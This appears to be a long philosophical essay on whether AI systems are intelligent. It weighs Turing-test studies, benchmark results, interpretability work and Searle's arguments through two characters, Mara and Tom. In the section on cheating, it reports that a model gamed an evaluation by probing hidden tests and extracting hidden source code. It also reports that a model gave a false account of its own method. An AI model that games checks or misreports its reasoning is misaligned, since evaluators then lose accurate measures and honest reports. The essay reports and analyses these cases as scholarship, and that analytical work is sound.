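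Churchland thought the answer would depend on whether neuroscientists find features of the brain that systematically match the features of mental states, as the motion of molecules matches temperature. Work on anaesthesia suggests how this might go. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions evidence that people lose consciousness when drugs disrupt connections and information flow within the cortex and between the cortex and the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain. The encyclopedia suggests that functionalists would welcome a basis for consciousness at that fairly abstract level, while a more biological basis, below the level of whole neurons, would favour Searle.

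Such experiments begin with people whose reports everyone trusts. Researchers compare brain activity when people are awake, and can later say what they experienced, with brain activity when they are not. They can then apply the resulting measure to a patient who cannot speak. Applying it to a machine is much harder to justify, because the measure might track a feature that matters only in brains. Researchers lack a theory that would justify this step, like the one physicists had when they extended the idea of temperature. In a gas, temperature is the average energy of moving molecules, but a space that contains only radiation also has a temperature. Physicists could extend the idea because their theory of why molecular motion makes things hot also applied to radiation.

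Tom needs a theory of that kind for intelligence. It would have to describe the inner nature in terms researchers can check without first deciding who is intelligent, and explain how it enables people to reason, learn and cope with new situations. If the explanation is right, interfering with that inner nature should damage those abilities in predictable ways. A system that lacks it should usually fail somewhere too, perhaps on problems unlike any its makers prepared it for. The perfect imitation would still be possible in principle, but Tom could recognise it by inspecting it, as the chemist recognises XYZ.

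Tom would also have to accept the result if it went against him. Block suggested in 1980 that people might need to revise their concept of understanding if some robots turned out to belong to the same natural kind as human beings. An essentialist who treats intelligence as something to discover, like the composition of water, cannot rule this out. Before anyone opens the program, Tom should be able to say what they would have to find in it for him to agree with Mara.

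## What current AI systems show

Tom still has no theory of the inner nature he is looking for, and Mara can't test her program on everything. Experiments on real AI systems could help either of them. Most of these experiments measure what a system does, but a few examine what happens inside it.

### Playing the imitation game

The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (not the Bergen who co-wrote the *Nature* comment) have run Turing's game with language models. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) describes an early version, in which each participant talked for five minutes with either a person or a machine and then judged which it was. Participants judged OpenAI's GPT-4 to be human 54 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist, and 67 per cent for real people.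 Unlike Turing's interrogator, they did not question a person and a machine side by side.

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen restored the side-by-side comparison of a person and a machine. They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers. In each of 1,023 games, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then had to say which was the person. An interrogator guessing at random would pick the machine half the time.

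| Machine | Persona? | All | Undergraduates | Online workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | yes | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa 3.1 | yes | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| LLaMa 3.1 | no | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | no | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | no | 21% | 17% | 25% |

The persona was a set of instructions to write like an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, keep most replies under five words and without full stops, and not pretend to know much about the world. Without the persona, the model was given only the goal of seeming human and some background about the game and recent news.

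Turing predicted that interrogators would be right at most 70 per cent of the time. They were right 77 per cent of the time against ELIZA and 64 per cent against GPT-4.5 without the persona. With the persona, they mistook GPT-4.5 for the human almost three times in four.

The naive capabilities view implies that GPT-4.5 became twice as intelligent when it was prompted to play a less knowledgeable persona. It also implies that GPT-4o is about as intelligent as ELIZA, which reacts to key words and cannot add two numbers. A more careful version of the view is that GPT-4.5 could already pass for a person and the persona brought this ability out. Passing for a person is a real ability, but it isn't the one that impressed Mara. Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. They most often cited style, such as a typing mistake,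 to explain their choices, and some judged ELIZA to be human because they didn't expect an AI to be so rude. Their verdicts were among the most accurate when they judged a witness to be human for not knowing something that any AI would know.

Jones and Bergen conclude that the Turing test measures how humanlike a machine is, and that it measures intelligence at most indirectly. They don't think simple tricks explain the whole result, because the machine had to seem more human than a person in the same game. The result is good evidence that the imitation was convincing, but convincingly imitating a teenager making small talk may not require much reasoning.

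Giving a chatbot a persona can also lead judges to excuse its mistakes. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman persuaded 33 per cent of judges that it was human by posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy writing in English. The philosopher Markus Pantsar told the news site Elaph that this was unfair, because the program's failings were much like those judges would expect from such a boy. Block's Aunt Bertha has the same advantage, since she could refer a question about relativity to her nephew.

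Rapaport borrows Daniel Dennett's distinction between friendly conversation and aggressive probing by an expert. Most of these games were friendly conversations. A machine that held up under aggressive probing would give Mara much better evidence, but Tom would be no more convinced, because he never doubted the quality of the program's answers.

### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is closer to what Mara has in mind. It is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the same model, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent.

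The difference came from the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, has a standard harness that gives every model the same plain interface and carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The other harness used features that OpenAI designed for its models, which preserve the model's private reasoning from one action to the next and condense the record of a long game. With those features, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even when ARC Prize set its reasoning effort to "none". That was 34 points higher than its score at maximum effort in the standard harness.

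OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent once it kept its reasoning and a condensed history (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). Without them, it had to work out the game afresh before every move, and it could no longer see its oldest moves as the record grew. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher figure, but the explanation is plausible, since a chess player who forgot every plan after every move would also play badly.

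Harding and Sharadin credit a model with an ability if it would reliably succeed under some suitable background conditions, so by their standard the 99.9 per cent score shows what Astra can do. But deciding what to write down for later is also an ability, and the standard harness tests it. ARC Prize thinks a future system with general intelligence should be able to solve the games with that harness. Mara can accept both scores as measurements of different abilities, but she can't accept either as *the* measure of the model's intelligence without saying which conditions count.

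She also has to say whether the ability belongs to the model alone or to the whole system. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that an assembled system scored 99.9 per cent, while OpenAI sells a model. It also reports that, with a harness built by Nvidia, another company's model, Claude Opus 5, went from scoring 30.2 per cent to completing every level. This fits the view of Barack and Jaegle, who attribute intelligence to an agent together with its context. Defenders of the systems reply similarly attributed understanding to the whole room and not to the man.

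The high score is still impressive, because with OpenAI's features and at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. If the games were new to it, this is evidence that it can cope with unfamiliar problems, which imitating human conversation would not explain. ARC Prize nevertheless declined to call Astra a general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world.

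### Cheating, and seeing the answers first

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's skill at software tasks by its time horizon. A model with a 50 per cent horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than for any public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task the model used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended on how METR treated such attempts.

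| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

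Extracting hidden source code takes some skill, so a cheating attempt is evidence of an ability, though not the one the task was supposed to measure. The second row resembles Harding and Sharadin's method of counting only the outputs in which a model "tries" to do the task. It also has the problem they warned about, a record based on too few problems, because discarding the cheating attempts left METR without data for several of its most informative long tasks.

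Counting the attempts as failures has the opposite fault. A student who copies an answer may or may not have been able to work it out. METR fell back on other evidence, including benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied and the general trend in AI capabilities, and judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals on software and research tasks. (OpenAI also had to approve METR's post, although METR says the review didn't alter its conclusions.)

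A model can also have seen a test's answers in its training data, without any cheating. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real programming problems, and a model solves one if its code passes tests it isn't shown. The problems come from public code that companies also use to train models. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the problems. For some problems, each model could reproduce the original human solution or specific wording from the problem statement.

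OpenAI also audited 138 problems that one of its older models often failed, and found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. In one case, the tests required a function name that the problem never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. A programmer who failed the roughly 82 faulty problems but solved all the others would score about 84 per cent on the full benchmark. The best models had reached 80.9 per cent. By then, a higher score might have reflected better memory of the original code rather than better programming. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its written reasoning included a detail from the software's later release notes.

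OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It later estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were also broken.

Failures like these are a serious problem for the naive version of the capabilities view, and essentialists sometimes treat them as a problem for the view as a whole. But in each case, researchers learned that the model had seen the solution, or that a bad test had rejected a correct answer, and changed their estimate of what the model could do. If anything, the cases make more sense if models have abilities that scores can measure inaccurately.

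### Right definition, wrong example

People sometimes say that a student has learned the words without understanding them. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested language models for something similar. They argue that a short exam is enough to test a person because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will make that mistake both when defining a haiku and when writing one, so a few questions will expose it.

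Let f be the function that assigns 1 to whatever a person or model would accept as a valid use of a concept and 0 to everything else, and let f* be the correct function. A keystone is a minimal set of questions S such that any human f that agrees with f* on S agrees with it everywhere. A model has potemkin understanding if its f agrees with f* on all of S but not everywhere.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether models that can define a concept can also apply it. Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and were correct 94.2 per cent of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed 40 per cent of the time to produce a suitable example of it, and 40 per cent of the time to edit an example as instructed. They also misclassified about 27.5 per cent of examples, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing (a scaled error rate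 of 0.55, where 1 is chance). GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not follow it, and, when asked, said that they did not rhyme.

Tom would expect this pattern from an imitation. Definitions of a haiku are common in the text that models learn from, so a model might reproduce one without being able to do anything else with the concept. Mara would say that better tests revealed that the models lacked an ability. They don't disagree about anything in the study. Its definition of understanding fits Mara's view, because a system understands a concept completely if its f matches f* everywhere, whatever is inside it. On that definition, a large enough version of Block's lookup table would understand haikus. The study therefore could not detect the case that worries Tom, in which a system gives only right answers without understanding them.

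Definitions may also not be a keystone for people, since many students can define a Nash equilibrium and then fail to recognise one. To address this, Mancoridis and colleagues simulated longer keystones that also required correct answers to several classification questions, but the models' later performance improved only modestly. They argue that people who understood the concepts would not make the models' mistakes, but they support this with examples, which are weaker evidence than testing people on the same questions.

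They think the mistakes show that the models' grasp of concepts is incoherent, and they measured this in two ways. In the first test, a model produced an example and then judged it in a separate query. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 per cent of the time, and another OpenAI model, o3-mini, about 1.5 per cent. In the second, a model wrote new questions about a concept, answered them, and graded its own answers. The failure rates were 23 per cent for GPT-4o and 33 per cent for o3-mini. The two tests covered different subjects, which may explain some of the difference in results. But if a single hidden defect caused both kinds of mistake, one would expect the same models to do badly on both tests.

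The models that Mancoridis and colleagues tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are a poor guide to how often models make such mistakes in 2026. But in January 2026 the software engineer George Mappouras made a similar complaint to Elaph, saying that a chatbot can accurately explain how an analog clock works but will probably fail to draw one showing a particular time. If later models can draw the clock, Mara will say that they have gained the ability. Tom will have to decide whether that counts as understanding or only better imitation.

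### Only one black box

In *AI and the human mind*, a published reply to the *Nature* comment, Vannacci (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues treat people and language models as the same kind of black box. Human intelligence is a natural phenomenon, and we get the concept of intelligence from it, but nobody fully understands how the human mind works. People designed and built language models, and we know their operating principles, which he describes as the statistical optimisation of token prediction (a token is a word or part of one). He thinks this mechanism is enough to explain what models do, so he sees no need to suppose that they understand anything. Before calling a system a general intelligence, he would want evidence that its known mechanism could not fully account for its behaviour.

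Vannacci is right that the two cases differ, and Tom relied on much the same difference when he trusted the visitor from another planet more than a program trained on human writing. Vannacci's criterion is harder to defend. A complete account of the voltages in a calculator explains why it displays 12, but this doesn't show that the calculator isn't adding 5 and 7, because the voltages are how it adds. Similarly, a complete account of how a model produces its answers might be an account of how it reasons. Vannacci could exempt people from the criterion, because they are the samples from which we get the concept. But he would still have to stop calling the visitor intelligent once its biologists explained how its brain worked.

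It is also easy to overestimate how much we know about the mechanism. We know that training rewarded the model for predicting tokens, but this does not explain how the model works, just as knowing that natural selection rewarded our ancestors for having surviving children does not explain how anyone plays chess. Engineers know every calculation the model performs, but generally not what those calculations accomplish together. Vannacci himself grants that a model's complexity makes it difficult to retrace how it reached an output. Some researchers are now trying to do that, and their results matter more to Tom than any test score.

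### A workspace in a language model

In July 2026 researchers at Anthropic reported that one of the company's Claude models had developed something like a global workspace. The idea comes from a theory that the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, in which specialised circuits do most of the brain's work without sharing their results. At any moment, a small amount of information enters a workspace that the other circuits can read. A person can then talk about that information, keep it in mind and reason with it.

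Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the part of a model's activity that it is in a position to put into words. As a model processes a text, it keeps a long list of numbers for each token. Dozens of layers update this list one after another, and the final version determines which token the model is likely to produce next. The researchers calculated how a small change to the list at a middle layer would affect the final lists at that point in the text and at later ones. They then averaged this effect over many positions in a thousand texts:

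J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(middle, t)

where h is the list of numbers, t is the position of the change, and t′ is the same position or a later one. Multiplying the list at a middle layer by J, and then applying the model's own last step, gives a ranking of words that the model is disposed to say. The averaging matters because a change may make a word more likely in one sentence for quite accidental reasons. What survives the average is a general disposition to use the word. The researchers call this method the Jacobian lens, and they call the activity it picks out the J-space.

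The J-space accounts for less than 10 per cent of the variation in a layer's activity, but it seems to have some important functions. When the model was asked to calculate 3² − 2 while writing an unrelated sentence, its J-space contained 9 and then 7, though neither number appeared in the sentence. Routine information, such as the number of characters in a line, was missing from the J-space unless the task required the model to use it deliberately.

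In the most informative experiment, the researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" in its J-space with "French". When questioned, the model said the passage was in French, gave "Bonjour" instead of "Hola" as the local word for "hello", and named the franc instead of the peseta as the country's old currency. But when it continued the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. When the researchers suppressed the J-space altogether, the model still wrote fluently and, according to Anthropic's summary, interacted normally but lost its higher-order functions.

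Some of these results may be less surprising than they sound, because the lens selects whatever affects the model's words across a wide range of texts and is therefore likely to find things with wide effects. That selection does not as easily explain why the same change altered every considered answer about the language but left the model's fluent Spanish intact. The method also finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and the researchers regard the picture it gives as approximate and incomplete.

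These results help Tom distinguish the model from Block's lookup table, which stores each reply separately. No single change to the table would turn Hola into Bonjour and pesetas into francs, so someone would have to find and rewrite each affected entry. In the model, one representation contributes to many answers, which resembles the general principles that Block thought his machine lacked. The results are also a step towards the sort of theory Tom needs. The researchers could identify the workspace without first deciding whether the model was intelligent, and interfering with it damaged flexible reasoning more than routine fluency, as the theory predicts. If Tom thinks intelligence depends on this kind of process, he now has some reason to agree with Mara about at least one model.

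Mara can also accept the results. She would say that they help explain an ability and predict what the model would do with new problems. But her definition does not require a workspace, so finding none would not have counted against her view.

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped to develop the workspace theory, discussed the work with one of its researchers while it was in progress. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, call it a landmark, which is perhaps to be expected from people whose theory it supports. But they also list ways in which the model differs from a brain:

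- In people, information enters the workspace suddenly and all at once, or not at all. Later analyses found something similar when the model read ambiguous material, but Dehaene and Naccache think the effect still needs a full demonstration.
- The J-space can hold about 25 active concepts, whereas most estimates for human working memory are three or four items. Many of the 25 overlap, and further analysis reduced them to about six coherent ideas.
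- The brain's workspace keeps itself active through loops between regions. The model passes information forward through its layers and does nothing until it receives some input, though each token it writes does become input for the next.
- The model has no body and no lasting memory of its own past.

A defender of the process view has to decide which of these differences matter. Dehaene and Naccache consider some irrelevant to whether a machine could achieve conscious processing. The brain probably needs neurons with long connections, for example, but a computer might do the same job another way. They take the absence of self-sustaining activity more seriously. Someone who thought intelligence required such activity could accept every experimental result in the Anthropic paper and still deny the model was intelligent.

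Looking inside a model can also give reason to distrust its explanations. Dehaene and Naccache mention earlier work by some of the same researchers on how a language model adds. When asked how it had reached an answer, the model gave an explanation that had little to do with the method it had used. An examiner who relied on that explanation would have credited the model with the wrong method. People also often invent reasons for their choices, so this is not a sign that the model lacks intelligence. But it does mean that asking Mara's program how it works would be a poor substitute for looking inside it.

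### Why Searle's view is out of reach

A follower of Searle could accept all of these findings and still deny that the program understands. The lens reads numbers in a program, and those numbers would be the same on any chip that ran the program correctly. The man in the Chinese room could repeat the experiment with a pencil, replacing the numbers for "Spanish" with those for "French" without knowing what any of them meant. Searle would say the researchers had described the program's syntax in more detail.

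On Searle's view, whether a system has a mind depends on the physical powers of its hardware, while the contents of the J-space depend on the program and its input. Researchers would therefore be equally likely to find a workspace whether or not the model has a mind, so finding one is not evidence either way.

Dehaene and Naccache disagree with Searle because they assume that being conscious of information is just having it enter the workspace, and that a machine could therefore do it. If they are right, evidence of a workspace in a model is evidence of conscious access. But the experiments on Claude can't show that they are right, since Searle would have predicted the same results. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether conscious access of this functional kind comes with any experience.

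To test Searle's view on AI systems, researchers would have to run the same program on physically different machines and look for a difference in the machines themselves, because the machines would all give the same answers. They would first need to know which of the brain's physical effects to look for.

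## Whether both sides mean the same thing by intelligence

Mara and Tom could agree about everything the program does and everything inside it, and still disagree about whether to call it intelligent. Perhaps they are using the word in two different senses. Searle thought much of the argument about artificial intelligence involved this ambiguity, and he was willing to call machines intelligent in one of the two senses.

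### Searle's two senses

In 1999 Searle reviewed a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil for The New York Review of Books. Kurzweil had predicted that computers would soon be far more intelligent than people. Searle replied that "intelligence" has an observer-independent sense and an observer-relative one. In the observer-independent sense, he was more intelligent than his dog, because he had mental processes that the dog could not have and could use them to solve problems that the dog could not. Calculators and computers have no intelligence in this sense, he argued, because they have no mental life. In the observer-relative sense, a chess machine can be more intelligent than the world champion, because it gets better results. Searle called this sense metaphorical but "perfectly legitimate", as long as nobody took it for a precise scientific term. He would have preferred the name "simulated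 cognition" to "artificial intelligence".

Searle's example was Deep Blue, the computer that had beaten the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, scored the position at the end of each line of play, and chose the move that led to the best score. Searle accepted that the machine produced better results. But he thought only Kasparov was literally playing chess, since the symbols inside Deep Blue could just as well have stood for dance steps.

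Searle granted Kurzweil, for the sake of argument, every prediction about what computers would be able to do. He could therefore accept everything Mara says about what her program can do, including that it can deal with new problems. He could even agree that it is more intelligent than Tom in the observer-relative sense, but he would still deny that it thinks, understands or wants anything.

Mara's sense of the word differs slightly from both of Searle's. Money is observer-relative because a piece of paper is money only if people treat it as money. But if a computer steers an aircraft around a mountain, the aircraft misses the mountain whatever anyone thinks about the computer. In the same review, Searle similarly counted the effect of Parkinson's implants on the brain as observer-independent. People's purposes explain why they built the autopilot, but its ability to avoid mountains is a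 fact about the autopilot. This leaves room for a third sense, the one the capabilities view needs, in which intelligence is a real ability that need not involve a mental life.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi raised a related objection in a 2014 letter to The New York Review of Books about Searle's treatment of information. He argued that whether something is food depends on both the substance and the organism that eats it, but that food is not a matter of opinion, because sand is never food. An ability can likewise depend on a task and a set of conditions without depending on anyone's interpretation. In his reply, Searle did not mention the food example and repeated that the information in books and computers exists only because of conscious minds.

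Floridi was answering "What Your Computer Can't Know", in which Searle reviewed Floridi's book and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom had argued that a machine far more intelligent than people might destroy them. Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, quotes Searle's answer that such machines have "literally speaking, no intelligence" and no motivation. Searle agreed that behaviour is all that matters if we want a computer to fly a plane. But he thought a malicious superintelligence would be a danger only if its malice were real, which would require consciousness. Hibbard thought Searle was wrong, because the danger lies in what a machine does.

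Hibbard is right about the danger. "Motivation" has the same two senses as "intelligence", and Searle's argument relies on the one that doesn't determine whether a machine is dangerous. A heat-seeking missile follows its target without any desire to cause harm. David Chalmers had avoided this problem in his own argument about superintelligence by stipulating that he would measure intelligence wholly by behaviour and dispositions to behave. In a passage quoted in Forumite (2022), *Searle vs Bostrom*, he says that systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were "truly conscious or intelligent".

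Searle's argument may be about more than words. New Savanna's *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence, almost, but not quite* (2017) calls his point about computation a "semantic quibble", since a machine might one day argue the point with us whatever we call it. But the post takes seriously his question of how much of the brain's biochemistry an artificial brain would have to duplicate. If the answer is at least some, the blogger thinks, computers will only ever have "artificial cleverness", though that might be enough for Mara.

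When Almond (2009), in *John Searle*, asked Searle whether a computer can think, he said it depended on what "computer" and "think" meant. He reasoned that people are computers because they can add one and one, and people think, so in that sense the answer is yes. He answered no only when he took the question to be whether computation is enough by itself for thinking. Even with the words clarified, his opponents still reject his claim that computation is not enough.

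### One scale or many abilities

A different ambiguity concerns whether intelligence is one thing or many. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) argues that AI researchers hold two conceptions of it, usually without saying so. Intelligence realists think there is a single universal capacity that science can discover, and that researchers can rank systems by how closely they approach it. Intelligence pluralists think there are many capacities, each tied to a kind of agent and its surroundings, with no common standard for ranking them. The two conceptions are the ends of a spectrum. For example, someone might believe in a single capacity but use separate tests for now because nobody has a good universal one.

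Desert ants find their way home across featureless ground by keeping track of how far they have walked and in which directions. In a forest, an animal that remembered landmarks would do much better. A realist can say that the ant and the forest animal solve the same problem, finding a path, by different methods. A pluralist replies that the problem is the same only as a human observer describes it, and that each animal's method is better only in its own surroundings.

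Oldenburg and colleagues point out that if every strategy that suits its environment is a form of intelligence, as pluralism holds, then every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything. They suggest that a pluralist would learn more by asking how dangerous, efficient or innovative a system is compared with specific other systems.

The two conceptions lead researchers to do different things and to read the same results differently.

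| Question | Realist tendency | Pluralist tendency |
|---|---|---|
| What should researchers build? | General-purpose models | Models specialised for a domain |
| How should they test models? | Combine many domains in one score | Test each ability separately |
| Why do larger models score higher? | They are approaching general intelligence | They match more statistical patterns in the tests |
| Why do models fail at easy tasks? | They need more training or better engineering | They work in a fundamentally different way from people |
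| Which risks come first? | A superintelligence pursuing its own goals | Harms in particular settings, such as biased criminal justice |
| What should the law regulate? | General capabilities | Particular uses |

Oldenburg and colleagues illustrate the disagreement with two well-known papers. In 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and his colleagues took GPT-4's competence in many fields as a sign of an early, incomplete general intelligence. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell had warned in 2021 against treating each narrow success as a first step towards general intelligence. She quoted the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon.

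Oldenburg and colleagues seem only partly right that such disagreements come mainly from different ideas of intelligence and that more data will not resolve them. Mitchell also thought that progress might run into an unexpected obstacle, which can be checked against the performance of later models. If one model keeps improving at many unrelated tasks, including tasks unlike those in its training, that is evidence against her warning under either conception of intelligence.

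The disagreement between Mara and Tom is also separate from the one between realists and pluralists. Legg and Hutter put every agent on one scale, so Oldenburg and colleagues treat them as realists, although their formula doesn't measure the process inside an agent. Barack and Jaegle also define intelligence as an ability, but they deny that different agents' intelligence can go on one scale, so Mara doesn't have to believe that a single number can measure it. On Tom's side, Block allowed that Martians with a completely different psychology could be intelligent, so Tom doesn't have to believe that intelligence requires one particular mechanism.

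### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, defend a version of the capabilities view that doesn't measure intelligence on a single scale. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. A system's intelligence is more general if it covers a wider range of goals and environments. There are so many goals and environments, and so many ways to sort and weigh them, that any overall score would be arbitrary. A system that scored 3.56 on one model of intelligence would score very differently on another model that is about equally plausible.

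They call an intelligence familiar to the extent that it resembles ours, and strange to the extent that it does not. It can be outwardly familiar, because it acts as we do, or inwardly familiar, because it does so by the same mechanisms. They expect AI to remain strange, combining superhuman abilities with errors that hardly any person would make. We would look strange to other creatures too, since we can't sense electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in our heads.

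Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main example is software that identifies objects in pictures. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that people see no difference but the software mislabels it. Critics have concluded that the software never learned the concept. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that such software responds consistently to real features of the image data that people can't see. They compare software that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle to a person fooled by an optical illusion, which nobody takes as proof that people lack general intelligence.

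A bizarre failure does not, on its own, show that an AI lacks general intelligence, nor does a high score on an IQ test show that it has it. One failure can tell us a lot about a person because certain abilities go together in people. Someone who can solve differential equations can almost certainly count the letters in a word, so if they can't, we suspect that someone else solved the equations. We can't assume that these abilities go together in a machine that learned in a different way. The short exams that Mancoridis and colleagues discussed have the same limitation, because they work only for test-takers who misunderstand things in the ways people do.

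If a system failed across many kinds of task, its intelligence would be less general by Chilson and Schwitzgebel's own definition. Some comparisons are also possible without a single scale. If one system does at least as well as another on every task and better on some, it ranks higher however the tasks are weighted. A machine that surpassed people at everything would therefore be more intelligent than people on any reasonable measure. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that such a machine is likely while AI is built so differently from us, but that is a forecast, not a consequence of their definition.

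Searle could find the same ambiguity in Chilson and Schwitzgebel's use of the word "goals". They say that an AI's makers impose its goals. If a goal has to be something the system wants, Searle would say that computers have no goals, and so no intelligence by this definition. If a goal is only an outcome that a system keeps working towards when circumstances change, a computer can have one without wanting anything. Chilson and Schwitzgebel need the second meaning to call today's AI intelligent without first showing that it has desires.

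### Is there anything to find?

Some people think Tom has misunderstood the word "intelligence". Cohn-Gordon argues in *GPT's Very Inhuman Mind*, an essay written when ChatGPT was new, that intelligence has no essence. He takes his main argument from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A tourist in Oxford sees all the colleges and departments and then asks where the university is. The tourist has made what Ryle called a category mistake, because the university is not another building. Ryle thought people make the same mistake when they look for intelligence as something separate from intelligent behaviour. Cohn-Gordon compares them to biologists who once looked for a life force, or *élan vital*, in addition to the physical body.

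The comparison with life helps Cohn-Gordon less than it seems to. Biologists gave up the life force, but they looked inside organisms and found cells, metabolism and DNA, rather than deciding that anything that looks alive is alive. Cohn-Gordon also mentions William Bateson, a biologist who could not believe that particles of matter in the cell carried heredity. His mistake is a good warning to anyone who can't imagine how a mechanical system could think. But the answer to Bateson was a structure inside the cell, and an essentialist hopes for a similar answer about intelligence. Neither Searle nor Block was looking for an extra ingredient on top of the physical or computational workings.

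Cohn-Gordon's other, more useful tool is the "deepity", a word Daniel Dennett popularised for a claim that is true but trivial on one reading, and on another would be important if true but is false. His example is the claim that language models are "stochastic parrots". It is trivially true if it means that they produce words with probabilities that depend on earlier words. If it means that they can answer only questions they have already seen, it would be important if true, but it is false. When he asked ChatGPT to translate a sentence into the language of the country whose capital is Madrid, it answered in Spanish.

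Asking what a slogan predicts is a good way to tell a factual disagreement from a verbal one, but it doesn't work for Tom's claim, which fits neither reading. He thinks a system could answer every new question well and still not be intelligent. That claim isn't trivial, yet no answer from the system could refute it. Cohn-Gordon, following Ryle, thinks nothing could be missing in such a case, and he concludes that ChatGPT genuinely understands, though less skilfully than a person. He would then have to say that Block's lookup table also understands, or explain why it doesn't.

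Turing may have thought that intelligence depends partly on the observer. In a 1948 report, he wrote that whether we regard something as behaving intelligently depends as much on our state of mind and training as on the thing itself. One person might see intelligence in a machine, while another who had worked out its rules might see none. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot reads him as holding that intelligence is response-dependent, meaning that whether something has it depends partly on how observers would respond. Many philosophers think of colour this way. On this view, a tomato is red because it would look red to normal viewers in daylight, so it is still red in a dark cupboard.

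On this reading, a machine is still intelligent after an engineer figures out how it works, as long as the observers who count are ordinary interrogators. But ordinary interrogators may be poor judges. Most of those in Jones and Bergen's experiment made small talk, and some took ELIZA's rudeness as a sign that it was human. The reading also conflicts with Searle, who thought that only the intelligence of machines depends on observers, and with Mara, whose program would have the same abilities even if nobody found it impressive.

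Rapaport cares less about what intelligence is than about whether people attribute it to a language model. People who do may confide in the model or let it make decisions for them, which has consequences even if the model isn't intelligent. Floridi disagrees with Rapaport about the machines, which he calls no cleverer than a toaster, but he also thinks that whether they can think is a less pressing problem than what digital systems can achieve. Rapaport's point is weaker where people rely on an ability that the system may not have. If a patient trusts a chatbot's diagnosis because it sounds intelligent, it matters whether the chatbot can diagnose illnesses.

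### Without the word

Chalmers has proposed testing whether a dispute is verbal by banning the disputed word and seeing whether people still disagree. If Mara and Tom stop saying "intelligent", Mara can say that the program solves unfamiliar problems, and Tom can agree. They could still disagree about at least three things.

One is whether the program's abilities will generalise, meaning whether it will do as well on problems unlike those anyone has tried. This is a factual question, and the answer doesn't depend on what either of them calls intelligence. Tom's interest in how the program works inside is useful here even to Mara. If an inspection showed that the program relied on a shortcut, such as matching words in the question, both should expect it to fail when the shortcut stops working.

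Another question is whether the program understands what it says. "Understand" is nearly as ambiguous as "intelligent", so they would need to be more specific. They might ask whether the program can apply a concept as well as define it, which they could test. They might ask whether something inside it represents the concept and contributes to many different answers, as the researchers at Anthropic asked about one of the company's models. Or they might ask whether its symbols mean anything to the program itself. Banning the word "intelligent" does not bring Searle and Cohn-Gordon any closer on this last question. Searle would answer no even if the answers to the other two were yes, and Cohn-Gordon would say that there is nothing further to ask.

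The third is whether the program is conscious. In his interview with Searle, Almond told a story about Elizabeth, a computer scientist who has suffered a loss and befriends Alan in a chat room. Alan says he is an AI program on a university supercomputer, and he seems to understand her and to care. When she visits the university, she finds that a student called Fred has been writing Alan's messages as a joke. Since a person wrote the messages, she has no reason to complain about their intelligence, but she is upset because nobody cared about her loss.

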